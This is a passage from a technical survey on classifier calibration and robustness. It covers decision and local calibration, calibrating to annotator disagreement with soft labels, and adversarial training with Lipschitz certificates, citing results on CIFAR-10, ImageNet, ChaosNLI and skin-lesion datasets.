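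The estimate of the cutoff error improves with the square root of the sample size, as an ordinary average does. At any threshold, first transforming the predictions with the best monotone function would reduce the user's expected loss by at most twice the cutoff error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves a similar link between avoidable decision loss and errors over intervals.

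Cutoff error still gives little weight to rare inputs. If we apply it to the event "the predicted label is correct", the overconfident group in the opening example contributes only 0.0175, the same as it does to ECE. If the cutoff error is c, the average gap within an interval that contains a fraction P of the inputs is at most c/P. With c = 0.0175 and P = 0.05, this bound allows a gap of 0.35.

### Decision calibration

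With more than two classes or actions, a single threshold is no longer enough. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore define calibration in terms of the losses that users face. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from taking action a when the true label is y. Predictions are decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, a(X))] = E[ℓ(Y, a(X))]

for every loss function in the set and every decision rule a(X) that would be optimal under one of those loss functions. Here Y is the true label and Ŷ is a label drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. The left side is the loss that a user would expect from the predictions, and the right side is the loss that actually occurs. If the two always match, users know their average loss in advance, and none of them could do better by switching to another rule in the set.

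Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary confidence calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either give a label or answer "I don't know" at a fixed penalty. It therefore guarantees nothing for a hospital that must choose between treatments with different risks. Whole-vector calibration covers every possible loss function, but checking it takes too many samples when there are many classes. Limiting users to K actions makes checking feasible, because the number of samples needed then grows only polynomially with K and the number of classes.

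In a test on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, the hospital had to decide whether to treat. Its actual loss was generally much greater than the predictions implied. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly searched for the decision rule with the largest mismatch and adjusted the predictions to reduce it, after which the actual and predicted losses almost agreed. The method also helped, though less, on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, using 40,000 images for recalibration.

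The guarantee holds on average over a population. A hospital can rely on it when planning for many patients, but can't use it to promise any one patient a low expected loss. Predictions can also be consistently wrong for a group of similar patients even when the guarantee holds.

### Calibration among similar inputs

Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, measure calibration around an individual input. Their local calibration error at x is

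LCE(x) = | Σ_i k(x, x_i) · (conf_i − correct_i) / Σ_i k(x, x_i) |,

where the sums run over test inputs in the same confidence bin as x. The term conf_i is the confidence for input x_i, and correct_i is 1 if its label is right and 0 otherwise. The weight k(x, x_i) decreases as the two inputs become less similar. For images, the researchers judge similarity by the internal features of a trained network, because distances between raw pixels often say little about content.

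A bandwidth controls how quickly the weights decrease. A very large bandwidth gives every input in the bin the same weight, so the result is the bin's ordinary calibration error. A tiny bandwidth compares each confidence with a single outcome, either 0 or 1. Luo and colleagues choose a value in between. The number of samples they need grows in proportion to 1/α⁴, where α is a lower bound on the average weight in any neighbourhood, so halving α multiplies that number by 16.

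In the best-calibrated bin of a standard ImageNet network, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.0061, but the average local error, measured over neighbourhoods of similar images, was 0.0411. The network tended to be overconfident in some neighbourhoods and underconfident in others, so these errors cancelled in the overall gap. Part of the difference may be chance, since small neighbourhoods produce gaps even for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

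Other results suggest that local calibration error does reflect real miscalibration. Luo and colleagues measured the worst calibration error in any of several groups, such as racial groups, on four tasks with faces, neighbourhood crime rates and criminal records. This error correlated at 0.57 to 0.80 with the largest local calibration error, but at only −0.20 to 0.10 with ECE. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) extends the local approach to all class probabilities at once.

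*Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out another advantage of local measures. Some recalibration methods correct confidence within each bin, and researchers then compute ECE with the same bins. This favours those methods because ECE then measures exactly what they optimised.

### Sparse regions and boundary regions

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, group inputs by how close they are to other data. They calculate an input's proximity from its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. Their measure, PIECE, is like ECE but compares confidence with accuracy among inputs that have the same confidence and proximity.

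Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.7 on every input. Half the inputs lie in a sparse region, where it is right 50% of the time, and half in a dense region, where it is right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy is 70%, which equals the confidence, so the ECE is 0. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in each region, so PIECE is 0.2.

Xiong and colleagues tested 504 pre-trained ImageNet networks. In more than 80% of them, accuracy differed significantly between sparse and dense regions for images with similar confidence, and most networks were less accurate in the sparse ones. Temperature scaling barely helped, which is unsurprising because it adjusts all inputs with the same number.

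However, sparse regions need not be near the decision boundary. In the running example, the data are densest at x = 0, exactly on the optimal boundary, and sparsest at extreme values of x, where labels are nearly certain. A measure that focuses on sparse regions would therefore emphasize these extreme inputs instead of the ambiguous ones near the boundary.

The formula works equally well with distance to the boundary in place of proximity. If the true frequencies are known, splitting inputs into finer groups cannot reduce the measured error, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. With real data, each group needs enough inputs to estimate its true frequency, and estimating distance requires running an attack on every input.

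### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines a predictor as multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each of them. The groups may overlap, but a program of limited complexity must be able to decide whether an input belongs to a given group. The original purpose was fairness. A bank could give everyone in a poor district the same low probability of repaying a loan, which would be calibrated for the district as a whole but unfair to residents with good prospects. Multicalibration rules this out if those residents can be identified from the data.

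A program can at least estimate which inputs lie within ε of this model's boundary, so those inputs could be such a group. Nobody can compute the true class probability η for real data, which usually rules out a group defined as the inputs with η between 0.4 and 0.6.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a multicalibrated predictor from labelled examples. It can also start from an existing predictor, and the result is no less accurate in terms of squared error. In the simplest analysis, a sufficient number of examples is proportional to

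log(number of groups) / (α⁶ s⁶),

where α is the permitted calibration error and s is the smallest fraction of the population that any group contains. Adding more groups costs little data, but halving the smallest group multiplies this bound by 64. The researchers improve on the bound with a more careful analysis, though rare groups remain expensive. The running time of the algorithm grows in proportion to the number of groups.

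### What stability adds to confidence

Local and group measures need labelled data, and an attack-based distance needs many computations per input. Stability under mild changes needs no labels and only a few extra predictions, so it would be a convenient way to find unreliable predictions. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether it provides information that confidence does not.

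They applied six mild changes to each image: a 2° rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a weak blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the fraction of changes that leave the label the same, and 1 minus the average change in confidence.

They first prove a relation between label changes and the logit margin. Let m be the margin of the original image, and let Δ be the list of changes in its logits. For class j to overtake the predicted class ŷ, it has to make up a gap of at least m, so Δ_j − Δ_ŷ ≥ m. This difference is at most |Δ_j| + |Δ_ŷ|, and the sum of two absolute values is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

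m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖, the logit displacement, is the Euclidean length of Δ. An image with a margin of 3, for example, can change its label only if its logits move by at least 2.12.

Whether a label changes depends on the margin and on how the logits move. The original logits already give the margin, so stability can add information about whether a prediction is correct only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same original logits.

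On unaltered images, the displacement hardly separated correct from wrong predictions. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins and found an AUROC of only 0.515. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

The consistency score did worse than plain confidence. For frozen convolutional networks, in which only the last layer learns the new task, the AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for confidence. The difference was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and consistency took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Consistency also did worse for transformers and for networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, but by smaller margins. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image beat confidence on the CIFAR-10 networks, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920, but that method doesn't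 count disagreements between predictions, as the consistency score does.

The result reversed when an attacker had manipulated the images. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an image in small steps to increase the network's error. They then measured how well each score separated clean from attacked images:

| Score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
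|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Confidence scored below 0.5 because the attacked images usually received higher confidence than the clean ones. The mild changes often revealed which images had been attacked, because those images had less stable labels. The best of these scores measured how far the network's internal features moved under the same six changes.

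An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it. When the attack's objective also included a strong reward for stability, at ε = 4/255, the AUROC of consistency fell to 0.09, but only 6% of attacks changed the label, compared with 98% without the reward. With a weaker reward, 70% changed the label and the AUROC was 0.67. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of this attack, and a better one might both change the label and evade the check.

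Consistency also helped when random noise in the images made the networks very overconfident. It detected errors better than the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. However, combining consistency with confidence improved results only when the researchers trained the combination on labelled examples of similar noise. Training it on other kinds of corruption gave almost no gain.

Measuring stability can't replace measuring calibration either, because poorly calibrated networks can still give stable predictions. One network had 79% accuracy but an average confidence of only 25.5%, and its consistency score was nearly as high as that of a well-trained network. On a set of retinal scans, frozen convolutional networks were right on only 62% to 65% of images but kept the same label under more than 91% of the mild changes. This was partly because some diseases were rare in the training data but common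 in the test data, so the networks predicted the wrong class confidently and stably.

The √2 inequality can also be used to certify that an image's label is stable. Kalita and Singh measured the largest displacement for each image in a separate unlabelled sample and set a threshold from these values. If a new image's margin exceeds the threshold, they certify that the six changes will not alter its label. The chance that an image is certified but its label changes anyway is at most a level chosen in advance, as long as new images resemble the sample. At a level of 5%, the method certified 23% of images, and 98.9% of the certified predictions were correct, compared with 82.6% of the others. The certified share ranged from 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks to 63.5% on an easier dataset for transformers. The certificate covers only these mild changes, not the worst perturbation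 an attacker could find.

### When recalibration changes decisions

If a measurement shows poor calibration, developers usually recalibrate the model on held-out data. Temperature scaling never changes a label, but other methods can. Platt scaling, for instance, fits an S-shaped curve that can shift predictions as well as stretch them. If it turns a prediction of 0.52 into 0.49, an applicant who was just above the threshold loses the loan, even though the ECE hardly changes.

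*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) studied this problem on nine credit datasets. For each dataset, Cavus trained up to 20 models and kept those whose AUROC was within 5% of the best. Cavus then measured disagreement, the fraction of these models that gave an applicant a different decision from the best model. Disagreement was close to zero for applicants with an average confidence above 0.90 and rose to between 50% and 80% near the threshold of 0.5. For applicants near the threshold, the decision depended heavily on which of several similarly good models the lender used.

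Cavus then recalibrated every model separately with Platt scaling, isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function) and beta calibration (which fits a more flexible curve). In five datasets the original models were poorly calibrated, and recalibration reduced both the ECE and the disagreement. In two others, with 1,000 and 1,319 applicants, the models were already well calibrated, and recalibration increased both measures. Cavus assigns the remaining two datasets to neither group.

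The suggested explanation is overfitting. The two small datasets left only about 200 to 264 applicants for recalibration, and a flexible method can correct for chance patterns in a sample that small as if they were real miscalibration. Each model then gets a slightly different correction, which moves some applicants across the threshold.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Cavus did not vary the size of the recalibration sample. The test sets were equally small. With about 200 applicants, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of several percent, so part of the increase could be noise. The changed decisions are still a concern, because a lender could try several defensible recalibration methods and keep the one that rejects a particular applicant, while overall accuracy and ECE look acceptable to an auditor.

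## The right confidence when people disagree about the label

Calibration measures compare predictions with recorded labels, and most datasets record one label per input. When several people label the same input, the dataset's developers usually keep the majority answer and discard the rest. This loses little information on clear inputs, but near a boundary the discarded answers may be the best available evidence that an input is ambiguous.

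Suppose 100 people label each of 1,000 photographs, and for each photograph 70 say "cat" and 30 say "dog". The dataset records only the majority label, so it says "cat" 1,000 times. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on each photograph is always right according to the dataset, so its calibration error is 0.3, while a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 1 has an error of 0.

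### Two references for calibration

The annotator distribution π(x) gives, for each label, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would assign it to x. The voted label is the one with the highest probability. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration against both the voted label and π(x). Voted-label calibration requires that, among predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p match the voted label. True-label calibration requires that a fraction p match a label drawn at random from π(x). The name "true-label" is a little misleading, since a randomly chosen annotator can be wrong. In the example above, a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated in the true-label sense.

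Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed how far apart the two references can be using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset is an extreme case because its creators chose sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced the human vote shares exactly would have an ECE of 25% against the voted labels. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an ECE of only 14%, even though its probabilities were much further from the human vote shares.

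Collecting more votes can make the problem worse. In the running example, suppose each annotator independently answers "class 1" with probability η(x), which is 0.55 at x = 0.1. A majority of 9 annotators then chooses class 1 about 62% of the time, and a majority of 51 does so about 76% of the time. With enough annotators, the voted label at x = 0.1 is almost always class 1.

### Why temperature scaling picks too low a temperature

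Tao and colleagues built a small dataset with three clusters of points in a plane. Annotators always agree on the two outer clusters, which belong to classes 0 and 2. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose class 1 and 30% choose class 2, so the voted label is always class 1. The researchers trained a small network on the voted labels and then recalibrated it with temperature scaling, fitting the temperature T to voted labels as well.

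Temperature scaling cut the ECE against the voted labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against the annotator distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard recalibration methods gave nearly the same result. The remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster. If the clusters are equally large, complete certainty about the middle one produces an error of 0.3/3, or 10 percentage points, which is close to what Tao and colleagues measured.

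The cause is the log score that developers use to choose T. Suppose 70% of annotators choose class 1 for a two-class input, and the network gives class 1 a lead of 2 logits. The network's confidence in class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2/T)), which is 0.88 at T = 1. The voted label is class 1, so the loss is minus the logarithm of this confidence and keeps falling as T falls towards 0. The loss against the annotator distribution is lowest when the confidence equals 0.7, which requires T = 2.36.

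The network's mistakes keep T from falling to 0, because a lower temperature raises the loss on wrong predictions. The chosen T balances the loss over all inputs, and voted labels on ambiguous inputs lower it. Tao and colleagues prove that the labels have this effect if the network predicts the majority label on the ambiguous inputs and is more confident than the annotators' split justifies. In the three-cluster experiment T was 0.62, so temperature scaling made the network more confident.

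The ambiguous points in this experiment need not be near the network's decision boundary. Annotators split 70:30 throughout the middle cluster, but a network trained on majority-vote labels predicts class 1 by a wide margin at the cluster's centre. A search for inputs with small logit margins or inputs close to the boundary would miss the points there.

### Results on photographs, text and skin lesions

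Tao and colleagues then compared several targets for choosing T on real classifiers. They fitted it to the voted labels, to the full annotator distribution, and to one randomly chosen annotator's answer per example. A fourth version needs no annotator data. It softens each voted label by the network's own average doubt about the voted labels, spread evenly over all classes. The table gives the ECE against the annotator distribution for one of the two networks they tested on each dataset:

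| Dataset and network | Voted labels | Full distribution | One random answer | Softened voted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% | 1.57% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% | 4.16% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 18.72% | 9.76% | 10.09% | 9.34% |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 22.25% | 5.13% | 5.07% | 5.05% |

CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Fitting the temperature to its voted labels gave 2.03, and fitting it to the annotator distribution gave 3.18.

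A single answer per example works because, averaged over many examples, the log score against random answers equals the log score against the full distribution. Developers could therefore have each calibration example labelled once, by a different random person, at no more than the usual cost. Taking a majority vote removes the information about disagreement. Consistent with this, when Tao and colleagues added annotators per image on CIFAR-10H, the error of ordinary temperature scaling grew.

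A more flexible calibration method does not make up for fitting to the wrong target. Dirichlet calibration recombines all the logits using a fitted matrix. It did worse than temperature scaling in seven of eight tests when Tao and colleagues fitted it to voted labels, but it reduced the ECE on CIFAR-10H with ResNet-50 to 1.25% when fitted to the annotator distribution.

Softening the voted labels is less reliable because it assumes that the network's uncertainty resembles the annotators'. For a second network on ISIC 2019, it gave a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 from the annotator distribution, and the ECE fell only from 17.04% to 15.49%.

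The results on skin lesions are weaker evidence than the others because the annotators were simulated. Tao and colleagues drew the labels from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. A melanoma got the label "melanoma" 73% of the time, whatever the image looked like. Clear and borderline melanomas had the same distribution of labels, so these tests can't show whether a method is less confident on the ambiguous images.

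Even with labels from real annotators, tuning the temperature mostly corrects average confidence. On CIFAR-10H, fitting the temperature to the full annotator distribution instead of voted labels cut ResNet-50's ECE by about two thirds, but only lowered its Brier score from 0.112 to 0.110. This version of the Brier score compares each prediction with the annotator distribution, so a perfect match would score 0. Baan and colleagues found something similar on ChaosNLI. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE against voted labels from 14% to 3%, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scaling left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the human vote shares almost exactly.

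Developers also have to decide what a probability should mean. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) gives the example of a question-answering system that assigns equal probability to every answer. This could mean that people would find all the answers plausible, or that the system doesn't know and users shouldn't trust it. On disputed inputs, a network calibrated to the distribution of annotators' labels will look underconfident when compared with labels chosen by vote, so a single number can't be calibrated to both.

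### Training on human label distributions

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The images are small and blurry enough for people to disagree about some of them. The researchers argued that a network should minimise its expected loss over the labels an image could have, and that human vote shares estimate the probabilities of those labels better than a single label does. They called the vote shares "soft labels", as opposed to "hard labels", which put all the probability on one class.

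Eight kinds of network were more accurate on average when trained on soft labels than on hard labels for the same images. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on photographs of related but different things, such as zebras in place of horses. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

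*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* gives weaker evidence on adversarial attacks than its title suggests. Under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, soft labels raised accuracy for five of the eight networks, lowered it for two and left one unchanged. Under projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, accuracy was 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft labels.

The clearest difference was that soft labels roughly halved the log score under the one-step attack. For one network it fell from 6.9 to 3.0, equivalent to raising the correct label's probability from 0.1% to 5%. The network still usually chose the wrong label, but with less confidence. Soft labels therefore improved calibration here but did little for label invariance.

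It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from human judgment. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticises earlier soft-label research for not systematically comparing human labels with label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability and needs no extra annotation. Peterson and colleagues did compare their labels with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. For all eight networks, human soft labels gave the better log score on held-out images when predictions were scored against the human vote shares, but mixup gave the better score when they were scored against the original single labels.

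*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for severity ratings of cyberbullying comments. Training on the label distribution brought a model's predictions closer to the human distribution in 9 of 10 test splits, but made it slightly worse at predicting a single held-out label.

### Human and model-made soft labels

Collecting several labels per image can also correct wrong labels, which would improve accuracy even if the softness of the labels had no effect. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects on 5,530 digit images. Some came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The others came from Ambiguous-MNIST, whose creators generated each image by mixing two digits and labelled it using a model's probabilities.

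The researchers recruited 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Each image received about six sets of answers. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones.

They then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the human soft labels. For LeNet, the most accurate of the three, accuracy on synthetic images about which people disagreed was 56.3% with the original, model-made labels, 60.7% with the new majority labels and 65.1% with the soft labels. Correcting the labels added 4.4 points, and softening them added another 4.4. On synthetic images about which people agreed, correcting added 14.8 points and softening added 4.0. On disputed MNIST images, correcting added nothing and softening added 2.9 points.

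The effect on calibration was larger. Pavlovic and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the network's probabilities, which is 0 when the two match. For LeNet on disputed MNIST images, the divergence was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with the soft labels.

Training on human soft labels also made networks less confident on the images that people were unsure about. For a network with two hidden layers on the synthetic digits, the rank correlation between its confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the model-made labels.

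These comparisons somewhat favour human labels, because the researchers scored the networks against labels from the same annotators. When they scored them against the model-made labels instead, the networks trained on those labels did better by about 28 points on disputed images. The test sets had only 457 and 373 images, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against applying the results to natural photographs or medical images. Their findings also concern only one way of making synthetic labels, and better methods might come closer to human judgment.

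### Does disagreement measure the true class probability?

Calibrating to annotators' vote shares calibrates a classifier to η(x) only if those shares are close to the true class probabilities. Vote shares can overstate or understate certainty. Suppose ten careful doctors each put the probability that a lump is malignant at 0.55, and each must choose one label. All ten may say "malignant", even though they all think the odds are nearly even. Conversely, a few careless answers can make a clear image look ambiguous.

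Small groups of annotators also give noisy estimates of how people would split on a label. If people would split 55:45 on an image, the share among six annotators has a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.07 among 51. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, the trained models predicted a held-out annotator's label with a Brier score of 0.49, better than the 0.61 for the other annotators' vote shares.

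In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attribute disagreement to four sources: difficult items, lasting differences between annotators, momentary lapses, and different but defensible interpretations. They tested this on 500 pairs of sentences for which four people had given labels and written explanations. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

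When an error was defined as a departure from the consensus, errors depended mostly on the item. The standard deviation of the effects was 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators. When an error was defined as a label that its own annotator later rejected, errors depended almost entirely on the annotator, with standard deviations of 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. Only disagreement that comes from the item is of much use for estimating η(x), and vote shares alone aren't enough to determine how much of the disagreement comes from the item.

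Carelessness seems to cause only a minority of the disagreement in some datasets. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research on two collections of human preferences between AI responses, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Much of the rest may reflect differences in values or perception. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), which argues for training on full label distributions, cites evidence that people's demographic background affects whether they judge a text to be polite. The distribution of labels therefore depends on who was asked as well as on the text. This may be acceptable for politeness, because there is no fact beyond what people think, but a developer still has to choose whose opinions count.

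Other tasks have a correct answer, and annotators may have more or less information about it than the classifier. DermaMNIST contains photographs of skin lesions shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, so doctors who agreed about the full photograph might disagree about the version the classifier receives. MNIST's original labels record which digit the writer meant, but Pavlovic and colleagues point out that most observers may see a 1 where the writer intended a 7.

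Experts can also agree and be wrong. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) asked six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 images of skin lesions that several neural networks had all misclassified and 80 that the networks had all classified correctly. When most of the dermatologists gave the same diagnosis, its agreement with the recorded diagnosis, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.08 on the misclassified images and 0.61 on the others. A classifier calibrated to these majority diagnoses would have been confident in many wrong answers.

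However, some of the recorded diagnoses may be wrong. Selecting images that every network misclassified also selects images with incorrect labels. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that experts agree only moderately even when they examine tissue under a microscope, dermatologists' gold standard.

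## Requiring the same label under every small change

Calibration near the boundary is hard to check because it depends on true class probabilities, which even a large group of annotators may estimate badly. Label invariance can be checked without knowing the right answer, by comparing the label a classifier gives an input with the labels it gives slightly changed versions of that input.

### Constant labels and correct labels

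A classifier g is label invariant at an input x if

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Researchers call the set of all these inputs x + δ the ball around x. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the usual name, local robustness, for the requirement that a classifier give every input in the ball the same label. This requirement doesn't depend on the true label or the classifier's confidence, so a classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies it everywhere, no matter how many of those labels are wrong.

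Yang and colleagues use the word "astute" for a classifier whose label is both constant and correct throughout the ball. The robust error is the fraction of inputs at which a classifier fails this stricter test:

robust error = P(g(X + δ) ≠ Y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error. As in the usual definition of adversarial examples, Y is the label of the original input X, even if the perturbation changes the true class.

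In the running example with ε = 0.5, the Bayes classifier is astute at a class 1 input only if x is above 0.5. Its robust error is 30.9%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always predicts class 1. The two errors are equal at ε = 1, and for larger ε the constant classifier has the lower robust error.

Robust error still does not depend on confidence, so the overconfident model with a logit lead of 200x has the same robust error as a model that matches η exactly.

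A classifier that uses at least two labels cannot be label invariant at every point of a continuous input space, because some inputs on opposite sides of its boundary are less than ε apart. Izza and Marques-Silva consider the existing definitions problematic and call attempts to certify robustness futile. That verdict is too harsh if the aim is only a low robust error, which is an average over the inputs that occur and can be close to zero if few of them lie near the boundary.

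### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the fraction that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so that some perturbation changes the label. No input belongs to both groups, and therefore

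robust error = natural error + boundary error.

For the Bayes classifier in the running example, the robust error is 30.9%, the sum of 15.9% natural error and 15.0% boundary error. All the boundary error comes from inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, where the more likely class has a true probability of at most 0.73. The formula gives these ambiguous inputs the same weight as a clear input next to a region where the classifier is confidently wrong.

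Zhang and colleagues also show that boundary errors can occur even when no input's class is ambiguous. In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of the edge of a stripe. A classifier that always predicts class 1 has a robust error of only 50%, because it gets half the inputs wrong but its prediction never changes.

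### Adversarial training

The most common way to pursue label invariance is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary training loss L with the worst loss in each ball:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the original label. The inner maximum has no simple formula for a neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use these steps for CIFAR-10:

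1. Start from a random perturbation within ±8/255 for every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Cut back any change larger than 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten moves, then update the weights using the perturbed image.

With the search, each training step takes about nine times the usual computation. The search may also miss the worst perturbation. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that training then minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so it guarantees nothing about the finished network.

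In the running example, adversarial training makes the network underconfident. If the class 1 score increases with x, the worst perturbation shifts every class 1 input down by ε and every class 0 input up by ε. The network therefore learns from classes whose means are 1 − ε and −(1 − ε), and its best logit lead is 2(1 − ε)x instead of 2x. With ε = 0.5, its confidence at x = 2 is 0.88, although the true probability is 0.98. The boundary stays at 0, so the robust error is the same as without adversarial training.

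Zhang and colleagues' own method, TRADES, follows their split of the robust error. For two classes, let f(x) be a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other, and let y be +1 or −1. TRADES minimises the average of

φ(f(x)·y) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ),

where φ is a loss that falls as its argument grows, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards correct labels. The second compares the network's scores at x and x′ and doesn't use the true label. It is small only if both scores are large and have the same sign, so it pushes the boundary away from every training input, including ambiguous ones.

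### The best results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 (7.9/255 for TRADES), and subtracting the published accuracies gives the two parts of the robust error:

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
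| Adversarial training, 2018 | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

The network in the last row was still the best in 2026, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names a modified version of the network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28%. But RobustBench also lists an attack adapted to the modification, which lowers that figure to 73.10%. All the robust accuracies in the table could fall in the same way, since an attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

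Label invariance also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same design on four benchmarks. The average drop in accuracy ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points.

Larger networks and more data won't close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and extrapolated the trend, which levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching this level with current methods would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

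### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

A certificate replaces the search for a bad perturbation with a proof that none exists. One kind of proof limits how fast a network's scores can change. A score function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

With two classes, let F be a single score whose sign determines the label, and suppose F changes by at most L per unit of distance. To change the label, a perturbation must move the score from F(x) to 0, so no perturbation smaller than |F(x)|/L can change it.

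With more classes, the certificate uses the logit margin m. Kalita and Singh's inequality states that the label can change only if the logits move by at least m/√2. Under the Euclidean distance, the input must then move by at least

m / (√2·L).

Therefore, if the margin is 3 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, no perturbation smaller than 2.12 can change the label. If the Lipschitz constant is known, the calculation needs only one run of the network.

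A useful value for L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but usually a very loose one, which shrinks the certificate in proportion. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, although the whole network may be far less sensitive. Developers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1, often by restricting the weights to orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of any vector.

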